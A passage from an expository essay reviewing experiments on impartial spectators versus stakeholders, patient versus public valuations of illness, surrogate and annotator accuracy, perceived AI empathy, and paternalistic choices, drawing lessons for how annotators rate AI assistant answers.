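Spectators in both Japan and the United States divided rewards almost exactly in proportion to work, contrary to the common claim that Japanese people prefer equality and Americans prefer proportional rewards. Konow and colleagues conclude that people apply proportionality from a distance and give equality more weight as a relationship becomes more personal. The stakeholders who had met fit this account well, since the fast workers among them gave up some of what they had earned.

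The anonymous stakeholders' choices are harder to interpret. Slow workers took 44% after doing 30% of the work, while fast workers took 71% after doing 70%. Both groups may have sincerely leaned towards equality and then added about 8 points for themselves. Or each worker may have chosen whichever rule paid better, which a spectator has no reason to do.

Meeting the other worker did not make people generous to everyone. Before dividing the money between themselves, the pairs who had met shared a larger pool with another pair whom they never saw. They kept 59% of it, although they had earned only 46%. (They did not know how much each pair had produced, so an equal split would have been the natural choice.)

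Spectators can favor the wrong rule even when they have nothing to gain from it. Flatmates, for example, may prefer not to keep count of who washed the dishes, and an annotator who judges their quarrel by counting dishes is applying a rule that suits strangers better.

### Spectators who take sides

A fixed fee removes the financial stake, but a spectator may still identify with somebody. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, tested this with 192 students at a German university. In each of twelve rounds, three people held arbitrary and usually unequal sums that added up to 120 units, and someone had to divide a further 180 units among them. If the three held 0, 20 and 100, for example, giving them 100, 80 and 0 would leave everyone with 100. Three kinds of people made these divisions:

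- Veiled stakeholders were among the three but did not know which sum was theirs.
- Involved spectators received a fixed fee for dividing the money. The experimenters had also put them through the same arbitrary procedure, which gave them a low, medium or high sum of their own.
- Detached observers received the same fixed fee, and their own sum was the same in every round.

Detached observers made everyone's sums equal in 68% of their decisions, veiled stakeholders in 57% and involved spectators in 54%. Aguiar and colleagues regard the equal outcome as the fair one because the starting sums were arbitrary. These results are compatible with the letters experiment, in which people had earned their unequal sums and spectators mostly left the sums unequal. In both experiments, uninvolved people seem to have cared about how the inequality arose.

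Involved spectators had no more to gain from the division than detached observers. Yet when they divided unequally, those with a low sum gave the person at the bottom about 20 units more than detached observers did. Those with a medium sum favoured the person in the middle by about 18 units, and those with a high sum favoured the person at the top by about 7. The statistical evidence for these last two groups is weaker. An annotator who once lived with someone who never washed up may also be an involved spectator.

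Aguiar and colleagues explain the veiled stakeholders' choices partly by attitudes to risk. Veiled stakeholders who described themselves as more willing to take risks left larger inequalities, as expected if they were gambling on getting the high sum. The relationship was not statistically significant among involved spectators and detached observers, who were not gambling, but its estimated size was not much smaller, and each of those groups had only 42 people. Risk-takers may therefore tolerate inequality for some reason other than the gamble.

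### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

People behind a veil of ignorance still have a stake in the outcome, but they don't know which choice would benefit them. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) reported five online studies, with 2,508 participants in total, in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees from fields of unequal density, with a bonus for every tree. The other three players were really computer programs. The participant then decided whether the group's AI assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields, or help the players who were worst off. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, while those behind the veil found out only afterwards.

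People behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off. In the two largest studies, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times those of people who knew their field. With an odds ratio of 2.6, for example, if 40% of people who knew their field chose the principle, 63% of people behind the veil would choose it. Two smaller studies gave odds ratios of 9.3 and 4.5, but these estimates were much less precise.

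The researchers then asked about a further round in which some participants stood to lose by the principle they had chosen, though the round was hypothetical, so nobody actually lost anything by keeping to it. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept to that principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Weidinger and colleagues see this as support for Rawls's idea that people go on endorsing what they chose behind the veil. But the veil did not have this effect on people who had chosen to maximize the harvest. Of these, 29% of the veiled participants kept to their choice, compared with 33% of the others.

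Participants behind the veil could have been insuring themselves against a bad field. In the first study, however, their attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in their choices, while whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off is likely to call that fair. The veil also made a difference in the fourth study, where participants knew that the other players were programs and so had nobody to be fair to.

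Offering only two principles may also have affected the results. An older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts for AI agents, offered four principles to 34 groups of five students. One was to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles for AI and acknowledge that Frohlich and Oppenheimer found support for them. People who prefer helping the worst-off to maximizing the total might still prefer a compromise to either.

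No participant in Weidinger and colleagues' studies was a spectator, and none rated an AI system's answers. The results are most useful for writing general principles, such as those an AI judge applies. A user asking about her own flatmate already knows her own position, so a developer cannot put her behind a veil of ignorance.

### How the wording changes the division

The fifth of these studies labelled the two principles "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them, but still showed charts of the outcomes. This time the veil had no statistically significant effect. The study had 235 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that people were responding to the words as well as to the outcomes.

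Spectators are sensitive to presentation too. Telle and Tjøtta (2023) recruited 206 spectators in the United States through an online marketplace for *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*. Each spectator read about two workers who had both turned down a guaranteed $1.40 for a 50% chance of $4. One had won and the other had received nothing. Some spectators typed how much of the $4 to move from the winner to the loser, which could be zero. Others first had to tick either "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute".

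The possible divisions were identical, yet the share of spectators who moved nothing rose from 12.3% to 38.0% when they had to tick a box first, and the average transfer fell from $1.69 to $1.02. Telle and Tjøtta suggest that the extra option may let people avoid a decision that could make them look bad, or give them room to think. It may also lead them to think it is proper to respect the result of a gamble that both workers chose.

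If so, a spectator's division does not directly measure how much equality the spectator wants. The same problem could arise when annotators rate chatbots. Adding a button for "both answers are fine" might change the annotators' apparent preferences, even if their views of the answers and the people affected stayed the same.

### What money leaves out

This evidence favours spectators over stakeholders in one respect, their freedom from self-interest. In the letters experiment, anonymous stakeholders took 57% of the money on average after doing 49% of the work, while spectators gave the worker in the corresponding position 45% of the money for 45% of the work. The stakeholders knew exactly how much each person had done, so information did not remove their bias, although it had in Konow's scenarios. However, the difference was moderate, and Aguiar and colleagues' results suggest that spectators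 may lose some of their advantage when they identify with one side.

These experiments mainly concern two parts of the rating breakdown used earlier, the weights w_ij that a rater gives to different people and the extra term x_i. Stakeholders tend to give themselves more weight than others, while detached spectators have less reason to favour anyone. A preference for paying people in proportion to their work belongs in the extra term, because it concerns what people deserve regardless of what the money will do for them. Spectators in Los Angeles and Osaka largely agreed on that rule, but they could do so without knowing anything about either worker's welfare.

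The experiments hardly test the other two parts, the rater's forecast of what will happen and the estimate v_ij of how well things go for each person. A spectator who gives someone $7 knows the person will receive $7 and doesn't have to know what it is worth to them. Suppose two workers have earned $14 and $6, and the slower one needs $10 for the train home. A spectator who knows only how many letters they prepared gives them $14 and $6, which is impartial but leaves the slower worker unable to afford the train. If the slower worker divided the money and took $10, an experimenter who didn't know about the train would record the extra $4 as selfishness.

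## How well can observers tell how other people fare?

To judge which outcome is better for other people, a spectator has to estimate how well each of them would fare (v_ij in the rating breakdown). Health economists have tested such estimates for decades, because they put values on illnesses by surveying people, most of whom have never had them.

### Putting a value on a year of illness

A health service with a limited budget has to compare treatments as different as a new hip and a cancer drug. Many health services use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines length and quality of life in one number. Each state of health has a value on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. An analyst calculates QALYs by multiplying the years a patient spends in each state by that state's value. Suppose a drug costs £24,000 and raises a patient's health from 0.60 to 0.75 for eight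 years. It adds 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 QALYs, so each QALY costs £20,000.

Researchers have three common ways of getting these values from people:

- In a time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the state. If they say eight, the value is 0.8.
- In a standard gamble, people choose between living in the state for certain and a treatment that gives them full health with probability p and otherwise kills them. The value is the p at which they find the two options equally good.
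- On a visual analogue scale, people mark a point on a line that runs from the worst to the best health they can imagine. They don't have to give anything up, so some economists doubt that the marks measure preferences at all.

It would take too long to interview people about every possible illness, so researchers use a standard questionnaire. Cooper's *Better data for better decisions* describes the EQ-5D-5L, which England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) prefers. Patients report their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on five levels, which allows 3,125 combinations. Members of the public, rather than the patients, judge how bad a selection of these combinations would be, and statisticians estimate the rest.

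### Patients value illness less harshly than other people do

Peeters (2011), in *Mind the gap*, pooled 30 studies in which both patients and non-patients valued health states. The non-patients were mostly members of the public, with some professionals and proxies. Patients gave higher values on average, but the size of the difference depended on the method.

| Method | Patients' average value minus non-patients' | Comparisons |
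|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 0.05 | 25 |
| Visual analogue scale | 0.04 | 22 |
| Standard gamble | 0.01 (not statistically significant) | 24 |

A difference of 0.05 in a time trade-off means that non-patients would give up six months more out of ten years than patients would to avoid the illness. A similar difference may not show up in the standard gamble, because most people are so reluctant to risk death that they give nearly every state a high value. Across all methods the difference was 0.20 standard deviations, so if the values follow a bell curve, the average patient gave a higher value than about 58% of non-patients.

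The studies varied a great deal around that average. Patients' and non-patients' valuations differed by 0.14 standard deviations when both groups valued a written description, and by 0.67 when patients valued their own health. In time trade-offs alone, the difference was 0.02 for descriptions and 0.24 for patients' own health, which is almost two and a half years out of ten. However, the 0.24 figure comes from three comparisons, and Peeters warns against drawing conclusions from these subgroups. If the pattern is real, having an illness does little to change how someone values a written description of it, and the gap arises mainly when patients value their own health instead of a description.

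Later studies have also found gaps. In *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (2025), cancer survivors and members of the public read the same ten descriptions. The public gave lower values to all ten. The average difference was 0.044, or about five months in ten years, after adjustment for age, sex, income and complications. In *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, van Dongen, van Hooff and colleagues (2019) studied 5,037 Dutch people with chronic back pain. They valued their own health at 0.515 on average, while the public's values for the same questionnaire answers averaged 0.445. Van Dongen and colleagues acknowledge that some other studies found that patients gave lower values than the public.

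### Why outsiders expect illness to be worse

In one version of this pattern, which researchers call the disability paradox, many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life although outsiders expect it to be poor. Part of the explanation is that outsiders imagine becoming ill when the question is about being ill. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* that a sighted person asked to value blindness tends to think about going blind. The first few months of blindness may well be terrible, but a time trade-off question typically covers ten years.

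Outsiders also concentrate on what an illness takes away. A description of someone who can't walk leaves out her friends, her job and her favourite television programmes, and healthy people who read it tend to overlook these when they judge how well her life is going.

Outsiders underestimate how far people adapt. In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed 82 articles that argue for using patients' values or the public's, and several of these distinguish kinds of adaptation. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up a wheelchair sport. Other people get much better at what they did before, change their goals, or revise their idea of what health means. Some are simply stoic and make their happiness depend only on what they can still achieve.

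Some of the gap, however, comes from the surveys of patients rather than from outsiders' mistakes. An 80-year-old who rates her health at 85 out of 100 may mean that it is good for her age. Brazier and colleagues mention a patient with a spinal cord injury who answered a question about walking as though it included getting around in a wheelchair. The people an illness has hit hardest may not answer surveys at all, which would make patients look better off than they are. And in a time trade-off, patients compare their lives with full health, which some of them haven't had for twenty years. Those patients have to imagine an unfamiliar state, as outsiders do when they rate an illness.

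The public may also underestimate how bad some conditions are. Brazier and colleagues cite some evidence that people with experience of mental health problems value such states lower than the public does. In one comparison of more than 3,000 patients with a public sample, anxiety and depression lowered patients' valuations more than the public's, while pain and limited mobility lowered patients' valuations less. People may adapt more easily to using a wheelchair than to depression, which can also spoil their enjoyment of things like friends and television. An annotator could therefore overestimate how much losing a leg will harm a user's life and underestimate the harm from depression.

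### Whose values should a health service use?

NICE bases its values on the preferences of a representative sample of the UK public. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers valuations from people who have the condition.

This choice affects which treatments look worthwhile, sometimes in an unexpected direction. If patients value the untreated illness at 0.65, where the public says 0.60, the £24,000 drug adds only 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 QALYs, at £30,000 each. The patients' higher valuation therefore makes the drug look like worse value. But a different drug, which keeps people alive for eight years in the untreated state, now adds 5.2 QALYs instead of 4.8. Patients' values thus favour extending life with an illness over relieving it, at least when only the untreated state's value changes.

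The most common argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the illness is like. Helgesson and colleagues found the opposing argument that the public should decide because it pays for health care through taxes or insurance. This argument is about authority, so it would hold even if the public knew very little about illness. Another argument against using patients' values is that patients have an incentive to make their condition look bad so that it gets more funding. Patients could do this, but surveys mostly show them rating their health higher than the public does, so exaggeration is unlikely to explain the gap.

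A more serious objection to patients' values is that adapting can mean settling for less. Someone who has given up hope of leaving the house may report being content, and a health service that relied on this report would have little reason to help her leave it. One reply is that coping really improves a person's life. If she has learned new skills and found things she enjoys, a valuation that ignores them is wrong about how she is doing.

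Both points can be right, because they concern different kinds of adaptation and partly different accounts of welfare. A hedonist should count the contentment of the woman who stays indoors toward her welfare if she really feels it. On an objective-list account, she may still be missing out on friendship or freedom of movement. But the objection gives little support to the public's values. Healthy people give low values largely because they fail to foresee adaptation, and they haven't considered which kinds of adaptation make a life better, so if their figure is closer to the truth about this woman, that is mostly luck.

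Brazier and colleagues discuss a compromise in which members of the public learn how patients experience a health state before they value it. The people who pay would still make the decision, and the approach resembles Harsanyi's rule that an observer should correct factual errors. Someone would still have to choose which facts about adaptation to present.

NICE has kept to the public's values but has replaced the old ones, which date from the early 1990s. It had declined to use a set published for England in 2018 because independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. For the new UK set, researchers asked 1,200 members of the public to judge states of health, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes*. On 27 August 2026 NICE confirmed that it would adopt this set, as ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) reports. (The ABPI is the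 British drug industry's trade association.)

NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* describes an assessment of 39 past decisions. Cancer medicines became more cost-effective under the new values, but the cost per QALY rose by 59% on average for medicines that don't affect how long people live. If a drug's price stays the same, that rise means it is now estimated to provide 37% fewer QALYs. Both sets of values come from the public, so the change isn't a result of consulting patients. Two careful surveys of spectators, done about thirty years apart with different questionnaires, can produce estimates of the same medicine's benefit that differ by that much.

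### How often relatives guess right

A valuation of an illness is about patients in general, but relatives sometimes have to judge for one particular patient, for example when she is in a coma and doctors need to know whether to restart her heart if it stops. In most US states, doctors must turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. The surrogate must therefore predict the patient's preference, whether or not following it would be good for her.

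*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical cases and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

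A coin toss would correctly answer a yes-or-no question half the time, so 68% is only somewhat better than chance. A harder test is to compare surrogates with someone who knows what most people want but nothing about the patient. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Someone who always answered "no" in such cases would be right three times out of four.

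Shalowitz and colleagues turned this idea into a simple rule. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they will refuse it. The rule is based only on what Americans in general want, but in the scenarios where the comparison was possible, it was right 78.5% of the time, about as often as surrogates who had known the patient for years (78.4%). These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68%.

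Surrogates whom patients had chosen themselves were no more accurate at predicting what the patient wanted than relatives whom the law would have picked. Surrogates who had discussed treatment preferences with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors, despite their medical knowledge, were less accurate than surrogates.

Surrogates may sometimes have reported what they themselves wanted for the patient, which would be more a difference in values than a wrong guess. They also have a lot at stake, unlike paid annotators. But annotators have never met the people whose conversations they judge, so there is no reason to expect them to predict individual preferences any better than surrogates do.

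### Reading emotions from a text

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, ran a test much closer to annotators' usual work. They asked 123 social media users to submit their own posts and tick the emotions each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six annotators then labelled each of the 729 posts. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

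Li and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement were 50%, the surrogates' 68% would give a kappa of (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. For the emotion labels, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The next table gives two other measures, calculated after a majority vote within each group and averaged over the emotions.

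| Who labelled the posts | Share of their labels that matched the author's | Share of the author's labels that they found |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 38% | 29% |
| Annotators different from the author | 36% | 24% |
| Language models | 38% | 50% |

All three groups were wrong about most of the emotions they reported. The people also missed most of the emotions the authors said they had expressed, and the models missed half. Annotators did slightly better when they shared the author's age group, gender and race. The models did better than people overall because they found more of the authors' emotions without being wrong in a larger share of their reports. On grief, sadness and curiosity, though, annotators similar to the author did about as well as the models or better. These models are now around two years old, so current ones may do better.

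Majority voting probably made the people look worse. If three annotators each notice something different in a post, none of their labels gets a majority, so all are discarded. The models agreed with one another more, so more of their labels were kept. A developer who combines annotators' verdicts by majority may lose some real perceptions in the same way.

Posts that contained "thank you" or "happy" caused little trouble. But one author introduced a pet dove called Toki in two short sentences and reported love, excitement and optimism, none of which was obvious from the words. Some Reddit posts made little sense without the rest of the discussion. Some authors ticked "neutral" for posts that looked emotional, and it is hard to say who was wrong. Li and colleagues treated authors' labels as correct, but admitted that some may have been careless and that nobody can check them against the feelings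 themselves.

### Judging comfort meant for someone else

If spectators have trouble telling what a person feels, they may also have trouble telling what would comfort that person. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people in four experiments to compare replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. GPT-4 wrote one reply in each pair and a person wrote the other. In the last two experiments, that person was a trained volunteer from a crisis helpline in Toronto. In the third experiment, the AI replies scored 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. Spectators preferred the AI reply 74% of the time when they didn't know the source and 62% of the time when they did.

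Nobody had the experiences in the accounts, at least not as part of the study, so nobody was comforted or annoyed by the replies. Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that recipients might judge the replies differently.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, put raters closer to the recipient's position. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, chose whether to hear from a person or an AI, and then rated the reply. They chose a person between 57% and 62% of the time but rated the AI replies higher. In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each, picking a person 58.4% of the time. The researchers then obtained replies to one or two of these situations, and the AI replies again scored higher, by about a quarter of a point on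 a seven-point scale.

Their third study used the accounts and replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, which allows a rough comparison. When spectators knew the source, the AI's lead in compassion was between 7% and 13% of the scale's range. Among people who imagined that the reply was for them, its lead in empathy was 3%. Spectators might exaggerate the advantage of an AI reply, but the comparison is suggestive at best because the questions were different and participants in the later study rated only replies from sources they had chosen.

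People who choose a human source may want another person to take the trouble to write to them, which a rating of the reply's content does not cover. Their choice may also reflect a general dislike of AI, as Wenger and colleagues note. Spectators who only compare two texts give no information about how much the recipient cares that a person made the effort.

*The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 155 live online conversations about news articles, 96 with a chatbot and 59 with another person. Participants thought the chatbots had less empathy than the human partners but rated the conversations with chatbots as better overall. The lower empathy ratings seem to contradict the spectators' judgments, but the studies differ. Liu and colleagues asked whether the partner had "genuine" empathy, a visible cue identified the bots, and the bots had instructions to write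 no more than two sentences at a time.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the conversations and rate both sides for empathy, without telling it which partners were chatbots. It too rated the chatbots lower on average, so the chatbot label can't fully explain the participants' lower ratings. Across individual conversations, however, its ratings correlated only weakly with the participants' ratings, at 0.20 for human partners and 0.06 for chatbots. An AI judge like this one could correctly report that chatbots seem less empathetic than people and still be almost useless for identifying the conversations in which a user felt understood.

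Developers sometimes ask annotators to take a particular user's point of view. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had six graduate students compare answers to programming questions on behalf of an invented user, either a beginner or an advanced developer. On standard questions, the students agreed 94% of the time (kappa = 0.80). Agreement was lower on questions that a language model had rewritten to suit the user, but Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the study inconclusive because there were only eight such comparisons and the answers were longer.

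Even the 94% measures agreement among spectators, not accuracy, since no real beginner confirmed their choices. The personal details also seem to matter. AI judges who took the beginner's side preferred GPT-5.1 to the older GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons on the standard questions and in 94% on the personalised ones. Consensus about a generic question may therefore be a poor guide to what a particular person needs.

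### Can a developer correct these errors?

A developer could correct spectators' estimates if the errors had a known direction and size. In the evidence on AI empathy, even the direction is unclear. It is fairly clear for physical illness, because most studies find that outsiders rate life with an illness lower than patients do.

The size is harder to pin down. Among the Dutch back-pain patients, adding 0.069 to each of the public's values would make the average right. But the margin of error that van Dongen and colleagues report around this average implies that individual gaps had a standard deviation of roughly 0.24, more than three times the gap itself. If the gaps follow a bell curve, nearly four in ten patients valued their own health lower than the public's values implied, and the correction would make the estimates for these patients worse. (Part of the spread is noise, since each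 patient marked a scale only once.)

Knowing more about the patients would help somewhat. The gap was 0.022 larger for patients with support from family and friends and 0.037 smaller for those with another illness. Other things being equal, the expected gap is therefore 0.059 larger for a supported patient with only back pain than for an unsupported patient with another illness, a difference almost as large as the average gap. Surprisingly, pain intensity made no significant difference.

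In reward learning, a mistake about how well someone fares does no harm if it equally affects both answers being compared, because it cancels out. An annotator who wrongly believes that life in a wheelchair is miserable can still tell which of two letters to a landlord makes the better case for a ramp.

The error matters when the answers lead to different states of health. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair asks a chatbot about an operation that has an 80% chance of restoring him to full health and a 20% chance of killing him. On the QALY scale, the operation is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. He values his present life at 0.85, so if his valuation is right, he would be better off declining. An annotator who values that life at 0.65 will prefer the answer that recommends the operation.

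Correcting the annotator's estimate by 0.05, the average gap in time trade-offs, raises it to 0.70, and the annotator still favours the operation. Correcting it by 0.24, the gap when patients value their own health, raises it to 0.89 and reverses the recommendation. The larger figure fits this man's situation better, but it comes from only three comparisons. The chatbot could ask him how he finds his life, but an annotator reading the finished conversation cannot.

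## Do observers want for others what others want for themselves?

An annotator who underestimates how satisfied wheelchair users are with their lives is wrong about a fact, and might rate differently if corrected. Other disagreements would remain even if the annotator knew the facts. A woman may know that her brother enjoys spending his wages in the week he gets them, and still think he ought to save. Economists have tested how often people act on views like hers. Psychologists have compared what victims of unfair treatment choose for themselves with what observers choose for them.

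### Taking impatient options away

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, had 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne decide what other people could choose. They called the first group choice architects and the second group choosers. Each option combined a payment on the day with a payment six months later, and taking more today always meant getting less in total. One of the menus looked like this:

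| Option | Today | In six months | Total | Choice architects who withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 | 5% |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | €11 | 15% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | €6 | 31% |

Nothing the architects did to a menu affected their own pay. They could also give advice, either by writing the chooser a message or by clicking a button that marked an option with a red asterisk and a warning from "a previous participant". An architect who only wanted to express disapproval could therefore do so without removing the option. The chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the highest-ranked available one, so removing an option could change what the chooser got but could not spare them any temptation or effort.

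Across the menus, 45% of the architects enforced some minimum level of patience and 38% never removed an option. Architects removed an option more often when choosing it would cost the chooser more money.

When architects removed options, they judged the smaller menu better for the chooser 65% of the time. They judged it worse about a quarter of the time, which is hard to reconcile with benevolence. To test whether architects were removing options just for something to do, Ambuehl and colleagues replaced the delayed payment with a laboratory currency that paid out the same day. Only the chooser knew the exchange rate, and it gave architects nothing to disapprove of. The share of rounds in which architects restricted the menu and called this helpful fell from 26% to 12%. Disapproval of impatience therefore seems to explain about half of these interventions. The rest may come from a wish to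 protect choosers from mistakes, or from a liking for control.

Economists often justify such restrictions by present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight. If the architects had been worried about that, they should have restricted the menus less when no reward was immediate. Ambuehl and colleagues tested this by delaying every payment by a week. The architects then chose more patiently for themselves and expected choosers to do the same, but they restricted the menus at least as much as before, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience in general.

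In most rounds, the architects knew nothing about the chooser's wishes. In four rounds, they saw a statement the chooser had picked, such as "I am an impatient person. I am happy with this." The largest immediate payment they allowed was only 31 cents higher for impatient people who were happy about it than for those who often regretted their decisions. On a menu that offered up to €5 today, the published estimates imply that they let the happy impatient choosers take about €3.45 on average, so many architects overrode what these choosers said they wanted.

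### Projecting ideals or projecting mistakes

People can have two quite different reasons for withholding the €4 option. One person has often grabbed early money and regretted it, and wants to save others from the same mistake. Another has never been tempted and thinks that everyone should be like that. A single decision looks the same either way, so Ambuehl and colleagues compared the restrictions people imposed with the choices they made for themselves:

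1. If people project their mistakes, those who choose impatiently for themselves should be the strictest with others.
2. If people project their ideals, those who choose patiently for themselves should be the strictest.
3. If people rely on accurate information about choosers in general, their own patience should make no difference.

Participants made their own choices online three to six days before coming to the laboratory. These choices also had a different format, with fixed sums and varying delays, which made it hard for participants to repeat an earlier answer just to be consistent.

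The results support the second prediction. Among people who restricted menus, the most patient allowed choosers about €1.04 less today than the least patient. Opinions about real policies followed the same pattern. Frequent binge drinkers were less supportive of a higher alcohol tax in Switzerland, and smokers were less supportive of a higher tobacco tax there. Ambuehl and colleagues asked about Switzerland so that participants in Germany would have nothing to lose, though smokers may still side with smokers in other countries.

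Part of this pattern arises because people wrongly assumed that others shared their tastes. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient architects expected. Architects also set stricter limits when they expected choosers to be patient, presumably because they thought few people would mind. Once Ambuehl and colleagues allowed for these expectations, the €1.04 difference shrank to €0.54 and was only marginally significant. In the most patient quarter of those who restricted menus, 30% underestimated how many choosers they were overruling, compared with 9% in the least patient quarter. Telling people what others actually chose did not correct the false assumption.

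Ambuehl and colleagues also made everyone pick a single option for the chooser, so nobody could leave the choice open. In this task, people who had never removed an option projected their own patience about as strongly as everyone else. They held similar views about what was good for choosers but had been unwilling to impose them. An annotator who compares two answers is in much the same position, because they have to judge which is better even if they would be reluctant to impose that judgment.

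In the rating breakdown used earlier, a projected ideal belongs in the extra term x_i if the observer admires saving for its own sake, and in the estimate of v_ij if the observer thinks saving will make the saver better off. Most of the architects said that their restrictions helped, which suggests that they were estimating v_ij. An informed-preference account of welfare implies that they were wrong about any chooser who understood the costs and still wanted €4 today, but they could be right on an objective-list account that includes prudence.

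### Telling people or deciding for them

Americans seem much more willing to inform people than to overrule them. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with about 14,000 spectators from the general population. Each spectator read about a stakeholder who could have either a safe $4 or an even chance of $10 or nothing. The spectator knew that the stakeholder had the odds wrong, was about to choose the gamble, and would have preferred the $4 if he had known the true odds.

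In the second experiment, each spectator faced one of three decisions:

| What the spectator could do | Share who did it |
|---|---|
| Remove the choice and give the stakeholder the $4 | 35.4% |
| Tell the stakeholder the true odds and let him choose | 82.5% |
| Give him the $4 rather than the gamble, with no way to let him choose | 69.8% |

The first two interventions should both leave the stakeholder with the $4 that he really prefers, yet more than twice as many spectators were willing to inform him as were willing to decide for him. The first experiment gave almost the same result. Spectators in that experiment behaved similarly whether the stakeholder had miscalculated the odds or received false information, and Republicans and Democrats behaved alike. Bartling and colleagues attribute the gap to respect for freedom of choice. Some spectators may also have doubted what they read about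 the stakeholder's preference, in which case informing him was safer.

Bartling and colleagues sort the spectators into types. They define a welfarist as someone who judges an intervention only by its effect on the stakeholder's welfare. The 35.4% who removed the choice count as welfarists who accept the stakeholder's own view of what is good for him. The 17.5% who would not even inform him count as welfarists who think the gamble is better for him, bringing the welfarist total to 52.9%. Libertarian paternalists want to help people get what they themselves prefer without limiting their options. They make up 34.4% (69.8 − 35.4), the spectators who thought the $4 was better but would not force it on anyone. The remaining 12.7% fit neither type.

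These shares are estimates for the population, since nobody made all three decisions. They also don't separate careless clicks from considered opinions, so a spectator who declined to inform the stakeholder because he wasn't paying attention would count as a welfarist with unusual views.

The third row of the table is the most directly relevant to differences of value. Three in ten spectators gave the stakeholder the gamble even though they knew he preferred the $4. They may have thought the gamble was better because it pays more on average ($5). Spectators who were more willing to take risks themselves were more likely to give him the gamble, which looks like projection again.

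### The safe choice that nobody wanted

People intervene less when the person choosing is well informed. In two experiments in *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024), participants could impose an option on someone choosing between a certain €15 and an 80% chance of €20. In the larger experiment, with 600 participants, 22% imposed an option when the chooser did not know the odds, compared with 8% when the chooser knew them. Much intervention therefore seems to be an attempt to correct errors.

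Grossmann then told participants which option an uninformed chooser would want if he knew the odds. Those who intervened were about 25 percentage points more likely to impose the safe €15 if the chooser preferred it. They were also about 13 points more likely to impose it if they preferred it themselves, but this estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero or as large as that of the chooser's preference. This is weaker evidence of projection than Ambuehl and colleagues found.

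Some participants imposed an option that neither they nor the chooser preferred. When both preferred the lottery, 11 of the 23 participants who intervened imposed the €15. When both preferred the €15, only 11 of the 54 who intervened imposed the lottery. The groups are small, but the difference is statistically significant. Grossmann suggests that people who impose a lottery may feel responsible if it pays nothing. Participants may have wanted for the chooser whatever they would find easiest to defend.

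### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Observers may also disagree with victims about how to respond to wrongdoing. Psychologists study this with the Justice Game. In the version that *Crowdsourcing punishment* describes, one player receives $10 and offers some of it to a second player. Suppose he keeps $9 and offers $1. The second player can accept this, compensate herself so that both get $9, or reverse the split so that she gets $9 and he gets $1. She gets $9 from either of the last two options, so by reversing the split she gains only the satisfaction of seeing him lose $8.

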